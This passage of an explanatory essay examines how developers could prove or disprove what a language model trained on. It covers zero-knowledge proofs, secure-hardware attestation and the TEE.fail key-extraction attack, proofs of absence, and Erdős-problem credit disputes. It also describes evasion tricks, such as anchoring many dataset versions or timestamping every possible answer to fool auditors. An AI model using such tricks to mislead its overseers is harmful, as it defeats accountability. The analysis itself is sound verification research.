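The 13 billion figure is the largest so far, but the proof covers only the data that trained the add-on. The model could have learned the combinatorics proof during its original training. Even for the add-on, Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a training step takes about a thousand times as much computation as the step itself. Proving a run of 10,000 steps would take 29 days on one GPU, although several GPUs could share the work.

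*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step. Its method ties each step to a committed dataset and compresses the proofs for a whole run into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in a fifth of a second.

For pretraining, however, *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) quotes an estimate that the proof would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself. At that rate, the proof for a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion.

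Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think random sampling could make this practical. The developer would anchor roots for its dataset, starting weights and model design, then publish hashes of intermediate results as training proceeds. Devices on the network cables would independently record what the computers sent each other. An auditor would demand proofs for randomly chosen numbers. If 1% of the numbers in a matrix were wrong, checking 4,605 of them would miss all the errors with probability 0.99^4605, or about 1 in 10²⁰.

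They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters. Nobody has built it, and their paper lists thirteen open problems. One is proving the backward pass, the part of a training step that calculates how to change the weights. They say nobody has done this for a model with a million parameters, though zkDL and Kaizen did it for larger models in simplified arithmetic rather than the GPU's own. The plan also leaves out reinforcement learning for now.

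### Letting the chip vouch for the training

*Secure hardware* offers a much cheaper route. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the rest of the computer can't read or change, and then sign a statement about what ran there. Such a statement is an *attestation*. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, use it for training on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU:

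1. The processor hashes the protected system, including the training software, as it starts.
2. The training software hashes each document that it reads, and later the finished weights.
3. The GPU supplies a signed report on its own state.
4. The processor's security software signs all of these hashes, with a key that Intel has certified.

Anyone can check the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates. The software can't read a document without hashing it, and even one extra page would change the hash, so the attestation covers the extra data that random replay tends to miss.

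Large datasets don't fit in protected memory, so the software reads documents from an ordinary disk in random order. A normal hash of the whole dataset would depend on that order. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each document together with its position number and multiply the results, modulo a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the software reads the documents in, but swapping or changing a document alters it.

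This took 5.6% of the running time on GPT-2 and 1.4% when fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The protected mode itself adds a little more overhead, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts at under 7% for running an 8-billion-parameter model and almost nothing for a larger one.

But if training starts from existing weights, the attestation doesn't cover the data behind those weights. In these experiments, the only model trained from scratch was the small GPT-2, on a single GPU. Leading developers train on many thousands of GPUs, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave training at that scale to future research. Much existing equipment also lacks the feature. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) points out that most secure hardware in use is in ordinary processors, which are too slow to train a large model. Its method therefore trains the model on a normal GPU and has the processor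 recompute random parts of the training, which brings back the sampling problem.

### What if the developer opens up the machine?

The reader also has to trust Intel and NVIDIA. Chantasantitam and colleagues assume nobody physically tampers with the hardware, which is reasonable when a customer rents a machine from a large cloud company but a weak assumption when the suspect owns the machine.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. They put a device they had built for under $1,000 between a server's memory and its main board, and watched the encrypted traffic. This let them recover the secret keys that Intel's processors use for attestation. An attacker with such a key can sign a false statement that passes Intel's checks. The researchers also showed that the attack undermines NVIDIA's protection for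 GPUs, which relies on the processor beside them. About four weeks earlier, researchers had announced two similar attacks on older servers, Battering RAM and WireTap, the latter largely from the same team. Intel and AMD replied that they don't claim their products can withstand physical attacks.

The combinatorics company could therefore run its training honestly and still fail to convince a determined critic. It would do better to rent the machines from a cloud provider with no stake in the dispute. Anchoring the attestation on the day of training would also help, because nobody could later forge it with keys obtained through a newer attack.

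Despite these attacks, secure hardware is probably the best option today for a dispute about one page. Replay would almost certainly miss the page, and zero-knowledge proofs still require far too much computation to cover the whole training of a large model.

### Proving that a text is missing

Suppose the company has convinced everyone that a certain dataset produced its model. It still has to show that the dataset doesn't contain the combinatorics page, preferably without disclosing all ten billion documents in it.

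It can do so if it sorted the hashes before building the Merkle tree. Here is a tree with eight documents and hashes shortened to four characters:

```
position    hash
   1        0412
   2        1b7e
   3        3c90
   4        5a21
   5        77f3
   6        9d08
   7        b64c
   8        e1aa
```

The hash of the combinatorics page is 6e05. In a sorted list, it would have to come between 5a21 and 77f3. The company reveals those two hashes, and for each one the three values that connect it to the root. A reader then checks three things:

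- Both hashes lead to the root that the company anchored before training.
- They are in positions 4 and 5, so there is no room between them. The left and right turns on the way to the root give the positions.
- 6e05 falls between them.

For ten billion documents, the proof takes 68 hashes, or about 2.2 kilobytes. It reveals the hashes of two other documents, and anyone with a copy of either document could recognise its hash.

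This works only if the whole tree is in order. A dishonest company could put 6e05 at the end, after e1aa, and still show the neighbours at positions 4 and 5. To rule this out, an auditor would have to check the full list of hashes once, or the company would have to prove the order in zero knowledge.

A *sparse Merkle tree* needs no sorting because it gives every possible hash its own fixed place. Almost all the places are empty, and software can represent large empty areas with a single value. The company shows that a document is missing by showing that its place is empty. *CoSMeTIC* (2026) uses these trees to prove whether a clinical study included a particular person's data. For a model, the training software would still have to confirm that each document it read was in the right place.

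### The same proof in other words

A proof of absence applies to one exact text. The company could truthfully prove that the combinatorics page is missing even if its training data contained any of these:

- the same page, saved with a different menu or an extra line break
- the solution in different notation
- a French translation
- a new write-up by a chatbot that had learned the solution from the page

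Each of them has a completely different hash. The first is fairly easy to deal with. The company could remove menus and spacing by a published rule, then hash short overlapping passages instead of whole documents. If a passage started at each of ten trillion words, the tree would have 44 levels, and a proof of absence would still take less than 3 kilobytes. The hashes would take up 320 terabytes, which a large developer could afford to store.

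Hashing shorter passages doesn't help with the other three. Spiesberger and colleagues found rewritten test questions throughout Olmo 3's training data, and standard filters removed few of them. A proof of absence would miss the rewritten questions for the same reason.

The company could instead search its data by meaning. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes how a developer could run any program on its committed data and publish only the answer and a zero-knowledge proof that it ran the program correctly. The program could ask a language model whether each document contains the key lemma. Secure hardware could do the same with less computation. But the answer would depend on the language model's judgement, and a "no" over ten billion documents would be an estimate rather than proof that the lemma was absent.

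Text from other models is the hardest case. Suppose the company trained on a million proofs that it bought from a supplier, which generated them with a model trained on the page. Those proofs might contain the lemma in a form nobody would connect with the page. Ruling this out would require the supplier to prove what its own model was trained on, and the developers of any model that generated data for the supplier would have to do the same.

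### False dates in an honest record

A proven dataset can still contain documents with wrong dates. Suppose the combinatorics page *is* in the company's data, with "14 May 2021" at the top. The anchored root proves that the page existed by June 2025. That would be excellent evidence for the critic, who could otherwise trace the page back only to May 2026. It wouldn't confirm the 2021 date, because the owner might have written the page in early 2025 and backdated it.

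The same problem affects a developer that promises a model with no knowledge after a certain year. The developer can prove that it used only documents labelled as older than that year, but this proof depends on the labels being correct. The 1913 model's builders could have hashed and anchored every volume, and the proof would have been valid even though one volume was about Czechoslovakia and Harvard's catalogue had misdated it to 1882.

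### What developers have to publish

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of models that were already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's template covers the main types of data, the large public datasets the developer used, and the latest date on which it collected data. For material from its own crawlers, the developer must list the top 10% of internet domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer.

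An obscure personal website would almost never appear on that list. The template also doesn't require a hash of the training data, so outsiders can't check the summary against the data or tell whether the developer later swapped some of it.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system. The summary must include where the data came from, roughly how much there was, when the developer collected it and first used it, and whether it includes synthetic data. The collection dates could help in a dispute about a training cutoff by putting the developer's claim on the public record, but they would not prove the claim.

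Both laws could become much more useful with little extra effort if they also required an anchored root for each dataset. Regulators wouldn't see any more of the data, but a developer that was later sued couldn't produce a tidier dataset and claim to have trained on it.

### Signed models and open data

Software companies have begun to sign models much as they sign programs. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The signer can also record the signature in a public log. Datasets can be signed too.

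A developer could put the hash of the weights and the root of the dataset in one signed statement. The signature would make a lie easier to attribute to the developer, though it wouldn't guarantee that the statement was true. The statement would also stop the developer from releasing one model for inspection and using another in the test.

A few developers publish their training data. The developers of the Pythia models also published the exact order in which training used it, so Choi and colleagues could test their memory method on models they hadn't trained. Anyone with enough GPUs can repeat part of such a run, and anyone can search the data for a test question or a lemma. Searching the data is more useful than a proof of absence because a person can look for paraphrases as well as exact copies.

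Even if a developer publishes everything, outsiders have to trust that it used no other data. They can check by replaying segments of training, but they have the same small chance of noticing one extra page. Still, a developer that publishes everything presumably has less to hide, and its mistakes are easier to find.

### Can anyone check the data without seeing it?

Most leading developers won't publish their training data. Much of the difference between models comes from the choice and mixture of sources, so a full list would help competitors. It would also help copyright owners who want to sue. Some of the data is personal, or comes under contracts that forbid sharing it. When xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, it argued that publishing even the summary the law requires would give away trade secrets.

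Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's messages, but a company that withholds its training data to avoid a lawsuit is asking the public to help it hide evidence. Neither concern justifies refusing a check that reveals only a yes or no.

Several groups have proposed such checks, mostly with treaties between rival countries in mind. In MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, devices on a data centre's network cables record hashes of the traffic. Inspectors later pick random pieces, and computers in a sealed room with no outside connection check them. Lawfare argues that software can do this better than human inspectors, because both sides can read its code and make sure it passes on only the answer, while people can't be made to forget a secret they have seen. The small trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute is an early example,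 though it used only public material.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests the finished model instead of the data. The developer commits to the model's weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves in zero knowledge how well the model predicts it. The main calculations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. The paper suggests using this test to look for memorised text. In the combinatorics case, it would prove that the company had reported the model's score on the page honestly. But a good score could mean either that the model had read the page or that the page's owner had copied it from the model.

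Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, give a more general reason to distrust such scores. Measuring how often a test wrongly flags a developer would require running it on otherwise identical models trained without the text, which nobody can afford to train. They recommend canary strings, watermarks, or getting the model to reproduce a long passage word for word. The first two work only for authors who added them in advance, and hardly any mathematician would have put a canary string in a web page in 2021.

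## How are disputes about what a model could have learned settled?

Mathematicians have had real disputes like the one over the combinatorics page, and have mostly settled them by searching old papers rather than using cryptography. The best-documented disputes concern the Erdős problems, more than a thousand questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Since 2023, Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester has collected them on a website that marks each one as open or solved.

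In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, but it had found existing papers that contained the solutions. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Bloom called the announcement a "dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that "open" on his website only meant that he didn't know of a paper with a solution.

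Calling a problem "open" is weak evidence that a model couldn't have read the answer. In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write that "open" roughly means at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find it. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how Sawhney tried ChatGPT as a new way to check the literature and immediately got a reference. He and Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more problems.

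### Seven hundred open problems

In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini, on all 700 Erdős problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checking step kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Of the 200 on which mathematicians reached a definite verdict, 137 were wrong, 50 were correct only for a misread or badly stated version of the problem, and 13 answered at least part of what Erdős had meant to ask.

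The researchers divided those 13 into four classes:

| Class | What happened | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous resolution | Aletheia found what seems to be the first solution | 652, 1051 |
| Partial AI solution | It was apparently first to answer one part of the problem | 654, 1040 |
| Independent rediscovery | It produced a solution, and people later found an earlier one | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
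| Literature identification | It found that a published solution already existed | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |

Only four of the answers seemed new, and the team's experts thought none of them would merit a research paper by itself. The team had once counted nine new solutions. The number fell because earlier work turned up as they searched further, consulted outside experts and published their results. None was dropped because of a mistake in a proof. Searching the literature took them longer than any other step. Further searching could still reduce the four, since Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound on novelty.

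Erdős Problem 333 shows how easily people overlook earlier work. On Christmas morning in 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof that he believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the problem. Erdős posed the question in 1980, three years after that paper.

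For the four rediscoveries, Feng and colleagues searched the logs of Aletheia's reasoning and found no sign that it had taken a solution directly from the earlier source. They warn, however, that it could have absorbed a solution in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism". The logs can't rule this out, so "independent rediscovery" is too strong a name for the class.

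### An exam question from 2012

Problem 397 is about the numbers C(*k*), where C(*k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from 2*k*. Erdős and a co-author asked whether there are only finitely many ways to make two products of such numbers equal without using the same number twice. Aletheia found infinitely many. One of them is

C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49).

In the example, C(3) × C(4) × C(50) = C(2) × C(6) × C(49). Both sides equal 5,544 times C(49), because C(3) is 20, C(4) is 70, C(2) is 6, C(6) is 924, and C(50) is 3.96 times C(49). This is the *k* = 3 case of Aletheia's general recipe, which uses *k*, 2*k* − 2 and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 2 on one side, and *k* − 1, 2*k* and 8*k*² − 8*k* + 1 on the other.

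GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, later produced the same counterexample. People then discovered that the problem was a variant of a question from the 2012 test that selected China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. One person had complained in an online forum that the question was "too easy".

Separate AI systems found the counterexample, but their developers may have trained them on the same forum. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that any of them worked it out, or that the counterexample is a natural one.

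### A remark from 1981

Problem 1089 asks how many points in *d*-dimensional space are needed to guarantee at least *n* different distances between them. For three distances in 100 dimensions, the number is between 5,051 and 5,152. Dividing it by 100² gives about 0.51, and this ratio approaches 1/2 as the number of dimensions grows. Erdős asked whether the number divided by *d*^(*n* − 1) has a limit for every *n*. It does, and for *n* of at least 2 the limit is 1/(*n* − 1)!.

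Aletheia took its upper bound from a 1983 paper by Bannai, Bannai and Stanton, which it cited. The team's experts eventually found that two of those mathematicians had already answered the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's log mentions the 1983 sequel many times but has no record of Aletheia opening the 1981 paper.

Feng and colleagues consider this a very likely case of subconscious plagiarism, which seems a little strong. Given the 1983 bound, the rest is a standard construction and a short calculation, so a model that had never seen the remark could easily reach the same answer.

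The table applies the critic's five claims to both problems:

| Claim | Problem 397 | Problem 1089 |
|---|---|---|
| A solution existed | Almost certainly by 2012, since examiners write model answers | Yes, in 1981 |
| It was public | The question was, and very probably a solution | Yes, in a published paper |
| A crawler could have collected it | Probably, from the forum | Unclear, since old papers are often scans or behind paywalls |
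| It was in the training data | Unknown | Unknown |
| The model learned it and used it | Unknown | Unknown |

In both cases, the missing evidence is a search of the training data. Anyone can look up a paper or a forum thread, but only Google could search that data, and Feng and colleagues report searching only the logs. They acknowledge that they would be unable to detect a leak from training.

Problem 659 is the closest to the combinatorics case, because the earlier work was on a personal blog. In 2014 Adam Sheffer posted essentially the same construction, without checking one of the arrangements of points that the full problem requires. The logs show that Aletheia did not open the blog in December 2025, but not whether a crawler had collected it in the previous eleven years.

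### A comment posted twelve days earlier

Dates were more useful for Problem 935, which concerns repeated prime factors in products of consecutive numbers. After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn noticed that Aletheia's construction was the same as one he had posted on 20 November 2025 in a comment on another Erdős problem. Aletheia's run began on 2 December, so his comment was already public.

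The team checked two ways Aletheia could have seen the comment. The comment was newer than the knowledge cutoff of Aletheia's base model, so the base model could not have learned it in training. The logs also showed that Aletheia had not opened the page during the run. Together these are good evidence that Aletheia did not copy van Doorn.

Google's cutoff and logs still leave some doubt, because outsiders have to trust them and a cutoff for the base model doesn't cover later training. The evidence also rules out only one source. Feng and colleagues describe the argument as well known to experts and about as hard as an exercise for a graduate student, so Aletheia could have learned it from one of many older texts.

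### What do logs and similar proofs add?

A dated log can show when a model produced a solution. Feng and colleagues say their internal logs would prove that Aletheia solved Problem 397 before its rivals, although they are happy to give up the credit. Such a log is much better evidence if the company anchored its hash at the time, because otherwise the company could have edited the log later.

A complete record of searches and opened pages can show that a model did not look up the answer during the run. This is simpler to show if the model has no network access. In Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark of 68 open Erdős problems, the models worked offline with a fixed collection of 476,000 mathematics papers from before the end of 2022. But a model can use what it learned in training without opening a page, and it may not write down where an idea came from.

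Searching the training data tests the fourth claim directly, and finding the text there settles it. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it can miss a reworded proof and no leading developer can yet prove what it trained on.

Of these kinds of evidence, only similarity between two proofs bears on whether a model *used* what it read. How much it adds depends on how often independent solvers find the same argument. Adamczewski and Bloom's results give a rough idea of how often that happens, because GPT-6 Astra solved some of their problems several times in separate attempts. On a first look, its two disproofs of Problem 1 were essentially the same, its six disproofs of Problem 74 used three different arguments, and its four proofs of Problem 126 also used three. That makes 22 pairs of solutions to the same problem, and between five and eight of them, or about 30%, share an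 argument.

Suppose a model that had read an earlier proof would reproduce its argument 90% of the time, and one that hadn't would find the same argument 30% of the time. A match then triples the odds of copying, so a reader who had thought copying 50% likely would now think it 75% likely. Two attempts by one model are probably more alike than a model's proof and a stranger's, so a match with a stranger's proof should count for somewhat more. Shared oddities, such as the labels that AI systems copied from Richard Schwartz's paper in the First Proof test, count for much more. None of this shows who copied whom, since the combinatorics page would match the model's proof just as well if the page's owner had copied that proof in 2026.

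### How lawyers searched OpenAI's training data

Copyright cases have gone further, because courts can order a company to open its records. In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for using its articles to train models. The newspaper had to show that the articles were in the training data, which OpenAI had not published.

The *New York Times* began its case against OpenAI with public evidence. It noted in its complaint that nytimes.com was the third-largest source in a filtered collection of Common Crawl text from 2019. It also included 100 examples in which GPT-4, given the opening of an article, continued it almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had manipulated prompts to get these results, and that old articles had spread to many other websites.

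Hundreds of matching words can't be a coincidence, so the examples were excellent evidence that GPT-4 had trained on the text of those articles. They did not show where OpenAI got the text, and they gave little evidence of whether GPT-4 had also trained on the millions of articles it did not reproduce.

The lawyers therefore had to search the data itself. In 2024 OpenAI provided two virtual machines so that experts for the *Times* and the *Daily News* could search for the newspapers' articles. By late November they had spent more than 150 hours searching. On 14 November, OpenAI's engineers erased the search results on one of the machines. They recovered most of the files but not the folder structure and file names, and the newspapers' lawyers said they could no longer use those files to determine where OpenAI had used the articles in its models.

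The lawyers said they had no reason to think the deletion was deliberate, and OpenAI blamed a settings change the lawyers had requested. Either way, OpenAI was the company accused of copying, and it controlled the only copy of the evidence. The experts could have protected their results by timestamping a list of file names and hashes each day and storing it elsewhere.

This route would not help the owner of the combinatorics page much. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the mathematical idea, and a model that had learned the idea could easily express it in new words.

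### Drafts that were never public

A dispute in September 2026 showed that a text can reach a developer without ever being public. OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about how fluids move, which carries a $1 million prize. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent about a year on related problems and had been putting their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

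Both sides gave dates, which The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) sets out:

```
15 August      Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain key results on related equations
22 August      Lean, a proof checker, accepts their first AI-generated proof
 1 September   OpenAI's agents start work, after rumours of a breakthrough
 5 September   the agents solve the Navier–Stokes problem
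```

The dates leave plenty of time for the rumours to have influenced OpenAI's choice of problem, as the company acknowledged, but they don't show what the model was trained on. According to a statement quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the Codex sessions or had access to them. He was told that it did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.

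OpenAI later said that its researchers and agents had not accessed the pair's private data. But according to *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026), it couldn't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Nobody has shown that the drafts were in the training data, and OpenAI has not disproved it. The five claims therefore don't quite form a chain, because the drafts existed and could have been in the training data even though no public crawler could have collected them.

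### When the problem is famous

At first, AI "solutions" to Erdős problems mostly turned out to be old. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that in most earlier cases, people had later found a solution in the literature. He was discussing an exception, Problem 728, which Barreto and Liam Price had solved with GPT-5.2 Pro.

Tao also started a public record of AI work on the Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts 57 cases in it where an AI system found an answer without significant human help and nobody has found comparable earlier work. In 24 other cases, people later found such work. By this count, about 30% of apparently new AI solutions had comparable earlier work. The true share may be higher, because people have had less time to search for work that came before the newest solutions.

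Most of those problems were obscure, but during 2026 AI also began to settle questions that whole fields had been watching. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof invents "a completely new bizarre code". *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that in November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

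It is far less plausible that somebody had already published these proofs without anyone noticing. Suppose each specialist on a problem has a 1% chance of coming across an obscure page that solves it. If five specialists work on the problem, all of them will miss the page 95% of the time. If 1,000 do, all of them will miss it only about once in 23,000 times.

Experts on famous problems also talk to each other, so a correct proof made public in 2021 would hardly have gone unnoticed for five years. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how rumours of OpenAI's proof reached Dor Minzer, a leading expert on the conjecture, almost four weeks before its release.

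Adamczewski and Bloom used the same reasoning for their benchmark of 68 problems. They argue that nobody knew a proof of any of them in August 2026, so a model with an earlier training cutoff cannot have learned one. Bloom chose difficult and interesting problems, most of which mathematicians had studied closely for decades. GPT-6 Astra solved two in the standard test and five when given more attempts. One of these, Problem 1, dates from 1931, and Erdős called it "perhaps my first serious problem". A proof could have existed without anyone recognising it, as with the remark from 1981, but that risk is small for a problem this well known.

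A famous problem is unlikely to have a complete proof that everyone overlooked, but the ideas behind a new proof may still come from older papers. OpenAI's model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood wrote that the model's paper did not properly cite a history of closely related ideas.

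### Who should have to prove what?

People often argue about the burden of proof without saying what they are trying to settle. If the question is who solved a problem first, the earlier author needs to prove only that the solution existed and, by custom, that it was public, whether or not the model read it. Feng and colleagues therefore give all the credit for their four rediscoveries to the original authors. Whether the model read the earlier solution matters when a company cites a result as evidence that its model can do original mathematics, or when a critic accuses the company of copying.

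There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the company, which chose to make the announcement, benefits from it, and has the logs and training data. So far, companies have shared little of this. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) points out that only ten of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts. A formal proof certificate doesn't help, because it shows that a proof is correct, not that it is new.

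No company can prove that an earlier solution doesn't exist. After the announcement about Erdős Problem 728, a forum user called KoishiChan, who had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly solved, searched for one and found nothing. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) acknowledges that one might still exist. And if any page with an early date were enough to discredit a result, a rival could quickly fake one.

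*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) suggests instead that groups of volunteer mathematicians study AI-generated proofs before anyone builds on them, and establish which ideas are new. Mathematicians will have to do this anyway to understand the proofs. But if a proper literature search took ten hours per result, the searches for OpenAI's October release alone would take one person about two years. It seems unfair to leave that work to volunteers when the company gets the publicity. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release has procedures for revising papers and citations, and promises better citations in future.

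It is probably fairest to place each burden of proof on the side that can get the evidence. The company should search the literature before it announces anything. A critic who then produces an earlier solution should have to show that it was public before the model's training ended. The company should then have to show whether the model saw that solution, because nobody else can. If it won't open its records, readers should treat the proof's origin as unknown rather than conclude that the model copied it.

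In the combinatorics dispute, the critic can so far trace the page back only to May 2026, so the company does not have to respond yet. If a reliable snapshot from 2022 turned up, logs showing that the model never opened the page would no longer be enough, because the model could have learned the proof in training. The company would then have to let an independent expert search the training data for the key lemma, in any notation, or stop presenting the proof as evidence of what its model can do alone.

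## Which methods hold up against mass-produced synthetic text?

The combinatorics dispute involves one doubtful page, but software can write, date and publish thousands of such pages with almost no human effort. A method for dating text therefore has to work even when fakes are this easy to make and checking each one still takes an expert's time.

### Backdated, edited and planted pages

Putting an old date on a new page takes a few seconds, or an afternoon if the forger also builds a convincing blog around it. The forger can't get a timestamp from 2021 without a stolen signing key or a broken algorithm. But few honest authors have one either, so readers who rejected every page without a timestamp would reject nearly all the genuine ones. Domain registries record when each domain was registered, which sometimes exposes a false date, but a forger can avoid this by buying an old site or using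 a free blogging service.

Editing an old page is often more effective, because the page's history is real. Suppose the owner of a genuine 2021 page about the problem pastes in the model's proof in April 2026. The domain is old, other sites have linked to the page for years, and the Wayback Machine has snapshots of the address from 2022. The edit will fool readers who only check that old snapshots exist, but not those who open them. If the archive's operator is also dishonest, as Archive.today's was, readers need a copy from a second archive or a hash, either one made before the edit. Search engines' date filters don't help. El Lahib and colleagues found that they often let through old pages with new text.

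A rival can use either trick to discredit a result by planting an "earlier" solution. The rival copies the published proof, has a chatbot change the notation, and posts it under a date before the original's. A script could do this for all 372 results in OpenAI's October release in a day, while experts might need hours to examine each page.

Requiring the critic to show an outside date stops most of this. The company can also save every page its literature search turns up and timestamp the copies before it announces anything. If the proof later appears on one of those pages, the saved copy will show that it was added afterward, but pages the search missed remain a risk.

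The rule is hard on a mathematician who really posted a solution in 2021 but has no archived snapshot of it. Anyone posting a solution today can largely avoid the problem by asking an archive to save the page, which takes about a minute.

### A perfect sheet of predictions

A timestamp can be genuine and still mislead. Suppose someone claims to foresee the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions about next year's news. Each question doubles the number of possible answer sheets, so there are

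2²⁰ = 1,048,576.

The forecaster writes all the sheets with a short program, combines their hashes in a Merkle tree and anchors the root. A laptop can do this in seconds. A year later, the forecaster publishes the one sheet whose predictions were all correct, with the 20 hashes (640 bytes) that connect it to the root.

That sheet did exist a year earlier. An honest forecaster who guessed at random would have one chance in 1,048,576 of getting everything right, so the result looks like extraordinary foresight. The length of the proof doesn't reveal the trick, because an honest author's timestamp often shares a tree with many strangers' files and so contains a similar list of hashes.

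Williams, in *An interesting scam involving timestamps*, imagines a company that uses this trick to attract investors. Every day it stamps 1,073,741,824 sheets, one for each combination of rises and falls in 30 large stocks, and the next day it shows only the correct one. After 30 days it seems to have made 900 correct predictions in a row.

The company needs only about 32 billion sheets in total, because it starts again each day. If investors made it commit to all 900 predictions before the first day, it would need 2⁹⁰⁰ sheets, which no computer could produce. But the company could still get a suspiciously good score on a longer sheet. With 100 questions, the best of a million random sheets would get about 74 right, and a single random sheet would do that well less than once in a million tries.

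The trick works only if somebody can list the possible answers. A three-page proof can take so many forms that a forger who timestamped random text would never produce a correct proof. But a company could use the trick on its training data by anchoring roots for a hundred versions of the dataset, each missing different websites. If accused of using a particular page, it could then show a version without that page.

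### How can readers rule out hidden guesses?

Readers need to know that the author stamped nothing else. Peter Todd, the creator of OpenTimestamps, explains that a timestamp can't show this, which requires what he calls "proof-of-non-publication". He compares it to checking whether a legal notice appeared in a newspaper. A court can establish that a notice never appeared by searching the newspaper's archive, if it knows which newspaper to check and has every issue.

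For predictions, the equivalent is *one public log per author*. The author announces in advance that only entries in this log count. The entries form a chain like Haber and Stornetta's receipts, so nobody can quietly remove one. The log also needs some rules:

- **Each entry covers one document.** Otherwise a single entry could be a root with a million sheets beneath it. The author has to publish a salted hash of the sheet itself.
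- **Everyone sees the same log.** Todd uses the term "consensus fraud" for giving two people different versions of what should be the same data. An author could otherwise show each reader the log that looks best.
- **The author has no other logs.** Someone with a thousand anonymous accounts could predict differently in each and later claim the best one. The log therefore works best for people and companies that are already known by name.

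A log also makes it possible to hold authors to a declared number of commitments. If an author declares N different sheets for the twenty questions, the chance that one is perfect by luck is N/2²⁰. Charging a fee per entry makes it expensive to cover every outcome. The table uses a fee of one cent.

| Sheets in the log | Chance that one is perfect by luck | Total fee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,048,576 | $0.01 |
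| 1,000 | 0.1% | $10 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | $1,000 |
| 1,048,576 | 100% | $10,486 |

An honest forecaster would hardly notice the fee. A cheat who only wanted to win an argument would probably not spend $10,486, but a company raising millions from investors would. A cheat needs only two entries to cover both answers to a single yes-or-no question. The log would have to charge the fee itself, because Todd's OpenTimestamps is free.

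*Full disclosure* requires the author to open every entry by a set date, including the wrong ones. In *Predic-tweet*, a small tool for posting predictions as hashes, the programmer shabda points out that people who post hashes on Twitter can reveal only the successes and rely on the public to forget the rest. In *Sealed Predictions*, George describes a website that doesn't let users delete claims and opens each one automatically on a date chosen in advance. But George could read the claims early, and the site doesn't anchor its hashes in a blockchain, so readers mostly have to trust the site about the dates.

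No technical system can force an author to reveal a text that only the author has, but readers can count every unopened entry as a wrong prediction. Similarly, a developer should publish one root for each stage of a model's training before that stage begins, and readers should ignore any other roots.

### What could machines write at the time?

An old enough timestamp can also show that a text didn't come from a modern text generator. In *Future-Proof Digital Timestamping*, Johnson describes timestamping an online journal before the release of GPT-4 so that future readers would know a person wrote it. Johnson reasoned that AI at the time could not have produced the articles.

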